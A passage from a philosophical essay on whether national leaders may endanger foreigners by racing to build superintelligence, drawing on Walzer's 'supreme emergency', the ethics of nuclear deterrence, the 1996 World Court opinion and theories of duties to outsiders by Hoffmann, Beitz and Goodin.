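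Applied to AI, Nagel's account gives leaders a good deal of freedom at home. They could tax citizens heavily to pay for data centres, for example. But courts and elections protect Kenyans from an American president much less than they protect Americans, so they justify much less ruthlessness towards Kenyans. Nagel allowed states to favour their own populations, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". He also thought that moral principles should be acceptable from each person's point of view, and not merely produce the best total outcome. A Kenyan might accept some danger from an American AI project if it protected her from a greater one, but it is hard to see why she would accept danger for the sake of American primacy.

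Bernard Williams, an English philosopher writing in the same year, asked what sort of person should hold such power. He wanted politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things even when they are necessary, because hardly anyone else can be relied on to refrain when they are unnecessary. His examples included misleading statements, broken promises and temporary alliances with distasteful people. Coady objects that many of these are not wrong in every circumstance, so a politician who does them may have nothing to feel guilty about. This objection doesn't undermine Williams's point about reluctance, which matters for AI because much of the evidence about a rival's progress is secret. A leader who dislikes endangering foreigners is more likely to question an alarming intelligence report, and to slow down if it turns out to be mistaken.

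### The bombing of German cities

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer considered much greater wrongs than a corrupt deal over school contracts. He borrowed the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill to describe an imminent and extreme threat to a community. He thought such a threat could override even the rule against deliberately killing civilians.

His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. A directive of June 1940 still forbade indiscriminate bombing. That November, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received orders simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 its targets were built-up areas, and explicitly not dockyards or aircraft factories. The campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

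Walzer held that a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Military defeat alone does not qualify, since a defeated country may lose some territory, pay an indemnity and carry on. Nazi rule over Europe would have been immeasurably worse. Walzer thought Britain faced a supreme emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and that bombing cities was justified then although it was also a crime. Nobody could be sure it would work, but he thought leaders in that position had to commit a definite crime for a chance of preventing an immeasurable evil. The bombing went on almost until the end of the war, long after this defence had stopped applying.

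Walzer was less certain about a threat to a single nation. An individual may not kill bystanders to save their own life, and he struggled to explain why a nation should be different. He decided that it was, "though not without hesitation and worry", partly because leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, for a moral principle.

Another of Walzer's cases is closer to the AI race because it concerns danger to neutrals. Early in the war, Churchill wanted to mine Norwegian waters to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. He argued that Britain was fighting for all the small countries Germany might attack next, so they should not obstruct Britain by insisting on their neutral rights. Walzer replied that a just cause gave Britain no right to put Norwegian lives at risk. Only a real emergency could override the Norwegians' rights, and Britain was then hoping for a quick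 victory, not trying to avoid defeat. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and occupied the country, and Germany's ore supply was safe for the rest of the war.

Most of the world's people are in the same position as the Norwegians were, because they have not joined the AI race. A government that endangers them cannot justify this merely by showing that its rival is worse.

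### Objections and replies

In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer allowed dirty hands only when a community's continued existence is at stake, a stricter test that neither of his 1973 examples would pass. But Coady thinks this still conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of their way of life. Foreign occupiers may restrict speech and religion without massacring anyone, and occupied peoples have often found ways to cope and sometimes to flourish. It is not at all obvious that avoiding such an occupation would justify slaughtering innocent people.

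Coady also has an objection that applies to any leader who cites the duties of office. In an emergency, general morality normally overrides the duties of a role. A doctor, for example, should break a patient's confidence if that is the only way to save a life. In Walzer's argument, the leader's duty to the community instead overrides the prohibition on killing innocent people. Yet political office has moral authority only because general morality supports it. Walzer would have to show that political office is an exception, and Coady doubts that it is.

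A further objection is that Walzer favoured states. If a state may kill civilians to survive, a stateless people facing destruction should be able to claim the same exemption, and the more groups that can claim it, the less exceptional it becomes. Coady would rather deny it to everyone. Walzer conceded that terrorism by a stateless group might be justified against genocidal oppression, but denied that any recent terrorists had faced such oppression. He rejected an absolute ban because he thought it amounted to refusing to think about what such a catastrophe would mean. In *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, Lund (2011) argues in Walzer's defence that the exemption has tight limits and fits with the rest of his views.

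Igor Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, keeps a much narrower exemption, which applies only to preventing the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement because enslaved people can hope to be freed, whereas extermination is irreversible. Primoratz also requires very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will work and that nothing else will. He rejects Walzer's wager because it gives too little weight to the people whose lives the leader is wagering. He considers the bombing of German cities an atrocity from the start.

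Primoratz also rejects panic as an excuse. The philosopher Brian Orend had suggested that leaders in a supreme emergency act under extreme duress, like a terrified animal, but Primoratz points out that Churchill's government was capable of rational thought when it chose to bomb cities. Governments also have months or years to think about AI policy, so they could hardly claim to be acting out of terror.

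These arguments are about deliberate killing, and a government in an AI race does not aim to kill anyone. Just war theorists are usually more lenient about deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that leaders in an emergency may take greater risks with enemy civilians' lives, provided that they attack only military targets. The harm must still be proportionate to what the attack achieves, and Bellamy is writing about enemy civilians, not neutrals. Michael Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks Walzer was wrong to treat intention as decisive. Neu holds that leaders who foresee that their policy will kill innocent people already have dirty hands. An AI race also differs from Neu's cases because it may kill nobody, but a leader could not escape blame just by saying that any deaths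 would be accidental.

### A rival's lead as an emergency

A president might believe that China is close to superintelligence, and want American laboratories to cut back on safety testing to get there first. Whether Walzer's argument could excuse the danger to the rest of the world depends first on whether the threat is imminent. In a preface he added to his book after the invasion of Iraq, he insisted that countries may go to war over the evil a regime is doing, but not over the evil it is capable of doing. Walzer wrote that people do not want to fight until they are threatened, because only then can they rightly fight. Racing is not war, so the standard might be somewhat lower. But a rival's lead is at most a capability, and it becomes an imminent threat only if the rival is also likely to use it soon to dominate others.

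The strongest reply is that waiting for such evidence could be fatal. A rival's lead could become a decisive strategic advantage before anyone outside the leading country understood what had happened. Britain could still fight after the fall of France, but a country facing a superintelligent opponent might have no second chance. On this argument, an emergency begins when the last opportunity to prevent a disaster is about to pass, even if the disaster is years away.

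This is a sensible revision of Walzer's test, since imminence is required to ensure that leaders have run out of better options. But leaders can nearly always believe that their last opportunity is passing. Governments have often justified preventive wars by claiming that a shift in the balance of power would soon leave them helpless. A leader who relies on the argument should therefore have evidence specific to the rival and the moment, including evidence that AGI would bring a decisive advantage.

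The threat must also be extreme. Losing export markets or some military influence to a rival would not count. Domination might count for Walzer if it ended the nation's life as a political community, but Primoratz's test would exclude it unless the rival meant to exterminate or expel people. He reasoned that subject peoples can hope for freedom. Superintelligence might remove that hope, because a regime that could watch everyone and no longer needed human soldiers or workers would be very hard to overthrow. If so, permanent subjection would belong much closer to extermination than Primoratz placed it.

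Racing would also have to be the last resort. A government that fears a rival's lead has other ways to protect itself, such as export controls and negotiation. Walzer thought the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991 had worked and made the 2003 invasion unnecessary. The dialogue between the United States and China on superintelligence is too new to say that talking has failed. Coady adds that leaders who plead necessity should be trying to change the circumstances that create it. A president who claimed to have no choice but to race, but had made no serious attempt at an agreement, would have a weak excuse.

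The AI case differs from the bombing of Germany mainly in whom the policy endangers. British bombs fell on Germans, while an AI system that escaped control could kill the people the race was supposed to protect. Walzer wrote that no government may put the lives of all its people at risk when any available action, even an immoral one, would avoid or reduce the risk. He meant this to support hard choices on a community's behalf, but it forbids racing if racing adds to the total danger. Suppose a race would cut the chance of foreign domination from 10 to 4 per cent and raise the chance of losing control of AI from 2 to 10 per cent. If the two disasters are equally bad and cannot both happen, the nation's total risk rises from 12 to 14 per cent. Real estimates are much disputed, but the supreme emergency defence works only if racing lowers the total risk.

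The two disasters may not be equally bad, either. Walzer described the end of a community as the greatest loss people can imagine, except for the destruction of humanity. His wager made sense for Britain because the bombing, terrible as it was, had limits that Nazi rule did not. In an AI race, the means could be as destructive as the danger they are meant to prevent. When he discussed Iraq, Walzer also argued that leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about the harm a war will do, because of the risks they impose on other people. Leaders who race while assuming that their engineers will solve the safety problems in time are optimistic in this way.

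In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could also invoke supreme emergency. If they could, leaders in Beijing would have the same excuse as leaders in Washington, just as both can use the realist's reasoning.

The defence would be strongest if a ruthless rival had rejected fair offers and was about to gain a lasting advantage, and there was strong evidence that racing would prevent this without adding much to the danger of losing control of AI. But a race that added so little danger would wrong outsiders much less, so the leader would have less to excuse.

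### Deceiving voters to protect outsiders

Dirty-hands reasoning can also support restraint. A president might win office by promising to keep the country ahead in AI, then come to believe that the next American system could endanger the world. If the legislature will not agree to a delay, she might secretly arrange one, let the rival catch up, and tell the public that work is continuing at full speed.

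She has lied to her voters and given away something she held on their behalf. By Walzer's 1973 standard, she might be right and still be guilty. His candidate who made a deal with the party boss also betrayed supporters who had backed him for his honesty, and did so for a much smaller gain. Walzer's later standard would permit her deception only if her own community's existence were at stake, which it would be if the system could kill everyone.

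If the danger were only to foreigners, the later standard would seem to rule out the deception. But Walzer thought leaders may also act for people abroad, since he believed other countries should have sent troops to stop the massacres in Rwanda in 1994. Primoratz's test applies to peoples rather than states, so it could more easily cover a leader who acts to prevent the extermination of a people abroad.

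Her justification is weakest on last resort, because she could make her case to the public, threaten to veto funding or resign in protest. By acting secretly, she prevents anyone from correcting her if she has misjudged the danger, and she avoids the public reckoning that Walzer thought dirty hands require. Some philosophers argue that citizens share the guilt when leaders do wrong on their behalf, but her voters chose the opposite policy, so the guilt would be hers alone. At the least, she should plan to confess and accept the loss of her office. A president who hid failed safety tests to keep racing would deceive the same voters and also endanger outsiders.

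A leader who openly gives up part of her country's lead deceives nobody. If the duty-to-race view were correct, she would still break a duty to her citizens, but Walzer's argument implies that breaking it could sometimes be right. Likewise, a leader with a duty to restrain might sometimes be right to race. Because the dirty-hands argument can justify breaking either duty, it does not by itself favour racing or restraint.

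The two policies usually need different amounts of justification. Exposing foreigners to a grave risk of death conflicts with the prohibitions on harm that Nagel thought still bind people in office, so a leader who does it needs something like an emergency as an excuse. Openly giving up part of a lead ordinarily needs only good reasons. It would need much more if it left the leader's own people at the mercy of a murderous rival, because restraint would then also expose innocent people to disaster.

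## Nuclear deterrence and risks imposed on the whole world, 1946 to 1996

Walzer meant "supreme emergency" to apply only rarely, but for about forty years the American and Soviet governments treated a danger to the whole world as ordinary policy. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate so destructively that no sensible enemy would risk it. Neither government wanted to carry out its threat, but the threat could work only if there was some chance that the government would do so. Leaders therefore protected their own people by keeping open the possibility of a war that could kill people everywhere. The debate about deterrence dealt more fully than any earlier one with whether leaders may do this.

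Some of the people endangered by nuclear deterrence wanted it. West Germany and Japan, for example, relied on American protection. But most countries had no part in the arrangement. In the 1980s, scientists warned of a "nuclear winter," in which smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests on other continents. A war over Berlin might then have caused starvation in Peru. Nuclear weapons also did harm in peacetime. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

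### When it is wrong to put others at risk

Nobody can live without putting other people at some risk. A driver on the way to buy milk has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and a rule against all such chances would forbid nearly everything. One alternative is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and compare the total with the benefits. Even small chances can then weigh heavily. If a policy carried one chance in a thousand each year of a war that would kill a billion outsiders, it would kill a million of them a year on average, although in most years nobody would die. But because the method compares only totals, it would also justify a government putting a few villagers in serious danger to save millions of commuters a little time. Most people think it matters who bears a risk and how they came to bear it.

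Consent can justify imposing a risk. A surgeon may expose a patient to a risk of death that would be criminal if the patient had refused the operation. Non-nuclear states never gave this kind of consent to nuclear deterrence. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, but signing did not amount to consent, because accepting rules for managing a danger one cannot escape is different from agreeing to the danger. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and a country that refused to sign would have been in just as much danger.

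Reciprocity is another possible excuse. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers can fairly expose one another to the ordinary risks of traffic, because each imposes about as much risk as they bear. A pilot whose plane crashes into a house lacks this excuse, since the people inside posed no similar danger to the pilot. On this view, Americans and Russians could partly justify to each other the nuclear risks they imposed, but they could not justify them to a Peruvian farmer, whose country threatened nobody with nuclear weapons.

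Defenders of deterrence have a better argument from shared benefit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye 2023) credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without war between great powers in four centuries. A third world war would have hurt many neutral countries even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If deterrence lowered the total danger to Peruvians, they had a reason to accept it even though nobody had asked them.

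This argument justifies only as much danger as the outsiders' own safety requires. A Peruvian might have accepted modest arsenals that could survive a surprise attack, but had no reason to accept extra weapons that served American or Soviet prestige. The benefit must also be likely, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to find out whether deterrence kept the peace.

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars so that people would drive more carefully. Nye replies that citizens living under deterrence do not suffer as the babies would. That is true but does not fully answer Ramsey. A baby who slept through the journey would still have a complaint against the driver, because the scheme works by putting innocent people in danger.

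### What Truman, Kennedy and Nixon offered to give up

American presidents sometimes tried to reduce these dangers by giving something up. Harry Truman's government made the first large offer in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after these controls were working.

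Baruch presented the choice as one between world peace and world destruction, appealing to Americans' own survival as well as everyone else's. Within days the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the controls later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it went no further.

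The United States therefore sacrificed nothing, and it kept its monopoly until the first Soviet test in 1949. The offer still matters because Truman evidently thought his office allowed him to trade away the world's most important military advantage on good enough terms. Those terms may not have been fair. The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make them.

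In 1963 John F. Kennedy reached agreement on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a televised address that July, he told Americans that the treaty would reduce tension, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and make the country safer than an unlimited arms race would. He also gave the effect of fallout on other countries as a reason to limit American nuclear testing, saying that the tests polluted the air of all nations "without their knowledge and without their consent".

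But the treaty allowed underground testing, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told senators that the treaty would help prolong American technological superiority, because the United States had more experience of testing underground. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the weapons laboratories stayed strong and the country was ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States could no longer test very large bombs, in which the Soviet Union was ahead, but its leaders did not think they were giving up their overall lead.

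In November 1969, without waiting for a treaty, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation, and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He told the public that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His government had also concluded that they were of little military use, because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and because the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. Some advisers added that a country with expensive weapons had no interest in developing a cheap one that poorer countries might copy.

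The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged twenty years later. This was a serious betrayal, but it did not leave Americans at the Soviet Union's mercy, because their safety had never depended on having biological weapons.

None of these presidents gave up a lead he thought decisive, so the three cases are weak evidence that a leader may accept real inferiority for the sake of foreigners. They are better evidence against the duty-to-race view, since Nixon gave up a capability he could have kept and Kennedy openly cited harm to other nations as a reason. A defender of that view could reply, with some justification, that both men were pursuing American advantage by cleverer means.

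### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

The large nuclear arsenals remained, and many moralists objected to them. They argued that because it would be wrong to destroy an enemy's cities, it is wrong to intend to do so, even if the enemy never attacks. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that intending a wrong act is not always wrong.

He imagined a leader who reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, preventing a terrible and unjust attack probably requires a real intention to retaliate against innocent people, because a bluff would probably fail. Second, this intention will very likely prevent the attack. Third, the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. Fourth, if the attack came anyway, the leader would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would then only kill more innocent people.

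Kavka then assumed that when a very great harm is at stake, a person should do whatever has the best expected result. He limited this assumption to cases where people would otherwise suffer serious injustice and where acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that the leader should form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. Intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, but a deterrent intention, if it works, prevents the occasion for the act from arising.

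It also follows that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate, because such a person does not intend to do what they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. A good leader might therefore have a duty to become morally worse, by trying to turn into someone who really would retaliate. Kavka distinguished the risk this leader takes from that of a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger. The driver deliberately risks killing someone by accident, whereas the leader risks one day killing deliberately.

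Kavka would let a leader make a sincere threat to kill innocent people if the threat is probably necessary, very likely to work and unlikely to be carried out. He thought such situations would be rare, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. In his own nuclear example, however, retaliation would kill civilians in nations outside the conflict and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. That would be much worse than the destruction of one country, so a threat on this scale seems to fail his third condition.

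Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejected the argument from wrongful intentions but thought there were strong moral arguments against deterrence. One could likewise object to the AI race without relying on wrongful intentions, since leaders who race may have no right to impose even a danger they do not intend.

### The bishops' three conditions

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the American National Conference of Catholic Bishops took a stricter view of intentions than Kavka. The bishops held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy of deterrence, and that a country may not destroy enemy cities even after losing its own. American officials assured them that the government did not target civilians as such. But the bishops learned that American plans listed 60 military targets in Moscow, and officials admitted that a large exchange limited to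 military targets would kill almost as many people as a direct attack on cities. The bishops replied that no government could justify killing a million people "indirectly" because they happened to live near a target.

They nevertheless gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance, following Pope John Paul II, who had said the year before that it could still be acceptable as a step towards disarmament. They set three conditions:

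1. Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so plans to fight and win a long nuclear war are unacceptable.
2. A country may seek enough weapons to deter an attack, but not superiority.
3. Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, and governments must judge each new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

Under these conditions a president could keep a deterrent for the time being, but could not build weapons that threatened to destroy the other side's forces in a first strike. The bishops also saw no circumstances that would justify starting a nuclear war, even a small one. They wrote that starting one meant entering a world "where we have no experience of control", and that nothing morally justified exposing the human community to that risk.

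Some bishops objected that deterrence had not led to much disarmament, and that governments might use even conditional acceptance of it to defend an arms build-up. Ten years later, USCCB's *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* reported that Catholics still disagreed about whether the conditions were being met. If a government may rely on a dangerous policy only while working to end it, someone has to judge whether it is still trying, and the bishops had no power to enforce their own judgement.

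The second condition conflicts directly with the duty-to-race view. A government can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, so beyond some point more weapons add little to its safety. The bishops could therefore tell a president to stop adding weapons at that point without telling him to leave the country undefended.

### Lowering the odds or refusing to gamble

Joseph Nye ran non-proliferation policy under Jimmy Carter, and wrote *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) partly to find out whether his work had been justified. Kirkus Reviews lists the book's five maxims. The first is that self-defence is a just but limited cause. The others are that leaders should never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and should minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

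In 2023, Nye still thought the central difficulty was that a deterrent has to be usable enough to frighten an enemy, but a weapon that is too easy to use makes a disaster more likely. Under his maxims, a leader may maintain a credible deterrent and extend it to allies, as long as they keep working to lower the risk. The maxims count against superiority when it would provoke the other side, and against complicated plans that work only if everyone behaves rationally.

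Some opponents argued that any lasting risk of nuclear war must eventually produce one. If the chance were 1 per cent every year, and each year were independent of the last, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63 per cent. Nye answered that the years are not independent, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, frightened leaders so badly that war became less likely in 1963. He also cited a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance is 1 per cent this year and each later year's chance is 80 per cent of the previous year's, the total risk for all time is about 5 per cent (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). Nye thought people could live moral lives with a risk of that size.

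Garwin's sum shows that a permanent danger need not make disaster certain, but it depends on the risk falling every year. It also doesn't settle who may accept the remaining 5 per cent. Nye believed the living owe future generations roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. This is a reasonable account of what one generation owes the next, but it is less convincing as an answer to people abroad, who were alive at the time and could have been asked whether they accepted the risk.

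In a 1985 essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that no one knew the odds that deterrence would fail. A few decades of peace were too short a record to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Theories of how wars begin contradicted one another, so experts could not even agree whether a new weapon made war more or less likely. Personal estimates were no better, because people who judge probabilities badly also tend to be overconfident. Goodin concluded that deterrence meant "playing the odds without knowing the odds". He thought it would be irresponsible to bet the family home that way, and much worse to bet millions of lives.

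Goodin proposed that leaders in this position think about what is possible instead of what is probable. If they can reliably make a catastrophe impossible, they should do that rather than adjust its likelihood in ways they cannot measure. He thought one superpower could achieve this by giving up its nuclear weapons and keeping only defensive conventional forces. The other would then have no reason to launch an all-out nuclear attack, since conquerors do not want to destroy what they hope to take. The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that the same reasoning would oblige people to remove every potential murder weapon from their homes. Goodin replied that we have long experience of kitchen knives and can estimate their danger fairly well.

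Goodin's argument would turn the duty-to-restrain view into a duty to disarm only if there are just two nuclear superpowers, the one that keeps its weapons is neither mad nor genocidal, and avoiding nuclear war matters at least as much as everything that disarmament puts at risk, including freedom from tyranny. Goodin admitted that the armed superpower might still explode a few bombs to support its threats. Nye objected that unilateral disarmament could embolden an aggressor and leave people both conquered and dead. This is a strong objection, because the claim that no aggressor would attack is itself a judgement about how leaders will behave, and Goodin had argued that such judgements are unreliable.

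### The World Court's opinion of 1996

Non-nuclear states eventually had some say through the United Nations. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the request to the World Court Project, a campaign led by groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists.

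In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in international law. It also held that threatening or using them would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether doing so would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake".

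The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote. But three of the seven dissenters thought nuclear weapons were illegal without exception, so ten of the fourteen judges accepted that their use was at least generally illegal, as Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 Advisory Opinion* points out.

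A leader cannot cite the opinion as permission to do anything necessary for national survival, because the judges left that question open. They did not treat a mere loss of advantage as a possible exception. They held that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be, which is close to the principle about intentions that Kavka had attacked. They agreed unanimously that states are obliged to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

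The International Court of Justice also recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. The court returned to such duties in its 2025 opinion on climate change. This obligation may be more useful to an outsider than the laws of war, because it applies to dangerous activities in peacetime.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

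Deterrence succeeds when nuclear weapons are not used, and many defences of it relied on the hope that they never would be. Those defences do not carry over to a race to build superintelligence. A leader in that race wants to use the system, so the policy succeeds only when the system is working, and the danger of losing control comes from building and running it.

This also changes what one country can achieve alone. Goodin thought that a single nuclear superpower would have nobody to fight an all-out nuclear war with, but a single AI developer could still lose control of its own system. If either the United States or China stopped and the other continued, a catastrophe would remain possible, so Goodin's reasoning supports a pause by one country much less than it supports an effective agreement to stop. His complaint about gambling without knowing the odds applies to AI at least as strongly,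 since nobody has decades of experience with superintelligence.

Nye compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because leaders could see in advance how a nuclear war would end, and this made them careful. Leaders cannot foresee the dangers of AI as clearly, since a system may seem safe and profitable until it fails. It is also unclear how much AI would be enough, because even a small gap between rivals might keep growing. This makes an AI race less stable than a nuclear balance and the bishops' rule of sufficiency harder to apply.

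A Peruvian farmer gained nothing from nuclear warheads except, perhaps, peace between the great powers, but could get better medicine and cheaper goods from AI. Outsiders may therefore have more reason to accept some risk from AI development than from nuclear weapons. This is a reason to build AI and share it, but it supports racing only if getting the benefits sooner is worth the extra danger to the people who bear it.

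Verification is probably the largest practical difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Countries could detect each other's atmospheric nuclear tests from far away and count missile silos by satellite. Underground tests were harder to identify, so the Americans wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than the Soviet Union would allow, which is partly why Kennedy could not get a complete test ban. Inspectors might be able to count AI chips and find large data centres, but the same machines can train a medical model or a military one, and a thief can copy the finished system.

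In this respect AI is more like biological weapons, which a government can develop in laboratories that look civilian. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without inspections because Soviet cheating would not leave the United States defenceless. A leader who believed that a hidden AI project could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage would reasonably demand much better evidence of compliance before giving up a lead. The rival would have reason to refuse inspections that kept it in second place, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

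## What officials owe to outsiders, from 1981

During the later Cold War, philosophers began a wider debate about how far a government may favour its own citizens over everyone else. They disagreed about whether compatriots matter more in themselves. But even those who thought officials should put citizens first set limits on this priority, with the strictest limits on policies that would harm people abroad.

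### Statesmen and the rights of strangers

In *Duties Beyond Borders* (Hoffmann, 1981), the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann argued that leaders cannot escape moral judgement, because they are human beings whose actions affect other human beings on both sides of the border. He wanted them to follow moral commands while paying attention to consequences. He wrote that leaders cannot follow even "Thou shalt not kill" to the point where "the cost clearly becomes a massive disutility to the national interest" (quoted in Baehr, 1982, *Boekbespreking van: Duties beyond Borders*).

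This rule lets a president disobey a command only if obeying it would cause the nation a massive and clear loss. Falling under a rival's domination would qualify, but reaching a new generation of AI six months late would not, unless the delay led to domination. The rule measures the loss from obeying only against the national interest, however, so a very large loss at home could apparently excuse an even larger one abroad.

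Hoffmann said more about outsiders in a 1987 lecture, published as *The Political Ethics of International Relations* (Hoffmann, 1988). He said that no statesman can neglect his own state's interests, but that people abroad have rights as human beings, not only through their governments. He rejected what he called moral warfare, in which a country respects other people's rights only if they share its values. A president who dismissed the claims of Chinese citizens because of China's system of government would be making this mistake. Hoffmann also complained that Weber's statesman had to pursue Germany's interest without limit, although Weber's philosophy gave no reason to rank Germany's goals above another nation's.

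The political theorist Charles Beitz wanted a more thorough change. Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, had already criticised what he called the morality of states, which treats states rather like persons, each with a right to run its own life without outside interference. Beitz thought the comparison misleading, and held that the justice of a society's institutions is what corresponds to a person's autonomy. He also thought countries had become so dependent on one another that principles of fair distribution should apply to the whole world, as they do within a state. He called his position cosmopolitan. Cosmopolitans treat individuals, wherever they live, as what ultimately matters in international affairs.

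Suppose Kenya's government accepted the danger from an American AI project in exchange for cheap computing. Under the morality of states, Kenyans would have little further complaint against the United States. A cosmopolitan would still ask how the deal affected individual Kenyans, whose government may never have consulted them.

### Goodin's lifeguards

If everyone matters equally, it is not obvious why a president should spend most of the day on Americans. Robert Goodin, who had argued against gambling on deterrence, offered an explanation in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He first pointed out that governments must treat foreigners better than their own citizens in some ways. A government may conscript and tax its citizens even when they live abroad, but it may not do this to foreigners living abroad. It may harm its own people by damming a river or allowing factory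 fumes, but it may not harm people across the border in these ways. American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million, but if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that cap on Canadians' claims.

Goodin used these legal rules as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, and they count against some familiar accounts of patriotism. On one account, sharing a nationality magnifies the duties people owe to everybody. The duty not to poison compatriots should then be stronger than the duty not to poison foreigners, but the rule about fumes makes the duty to foreigners stronger. On another account, a nation is a mutual-benefit society whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. This would explain why a government may impose burdens on its own people that it may not impose on others. But such a society would have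 no reason to support citizens whose disabilities prevent them from ever contributing, and it would have to admit every guest worker who contributes more than they take. Countries do support these citizens, rightly in Goodin's view, and often exclude these workers.

Goodin compares states to lifeguards. If hundreds of people on a beach all swim out to save one swimmer, several may drown. It works better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to do what everyone had some duty to do. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons. Goodin thought national borders likewise assign each person in the world a protector. On this account, Americans matter no more than anyone else, and a president puts them first because dividing responsibility this way is an efficient way to look after everybody.

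The duty not to harm people needs no such division of labour. Everyone on the beach can refrain from drowning swimmers at the same time, so there is nothing to gain by making it one person's job. A lifeguard who drives a speedboat through the swimmers in a colleague's zone to reach her own zone faster can't defend herself by saying that those swimmers were someone else's responsibility. Her appointment gave her extra duties to some people but didn't change her duty not to run over the rest. Goodin therefore held that a state does at least a prima facie wrong when it injures another state's citizens, and that their own state should demand redress.

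Nobody could demand redress after an AI disaster that killed everyone, but another part of Goodin's theory applies before the disaster. He thought that all states become responsible for a person whose assigned protector is missing, unwilling or unable to help. He had refugees in mind, but the same reasoning applies to Kenyans, whose government, however competent, cannot protect them from an AI system built in the United States or China. Goodin admitted that the duty to take in refugees falls on states as a group and on none in particular. Responsibility for AI is easier to assign, because only a few governments can restrain the leading laboratories. Those governments have to act even though nobody appointed them, just as the only person near a drowning swimmer has to help.

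Realists reply that a weak state protects no one. Goodin could accept part of this, since he thought every state should have enough resources to look after the people in its charge. But a state may need much less than the largest AI lead it could get to do that.

### McMahan on favouring one's own

Many people will find Goodin's explanation too cold. Jeff McMahan objected to similar accounts of the family because no parent could really believe that their special duties to their own child are a matter of administrative efficiency. In his 1997 essay *The Limits of National Partiality*, he looked for a deeper basis for favouring compatriots and found one, but he still put a strict limit on harming outsiders.

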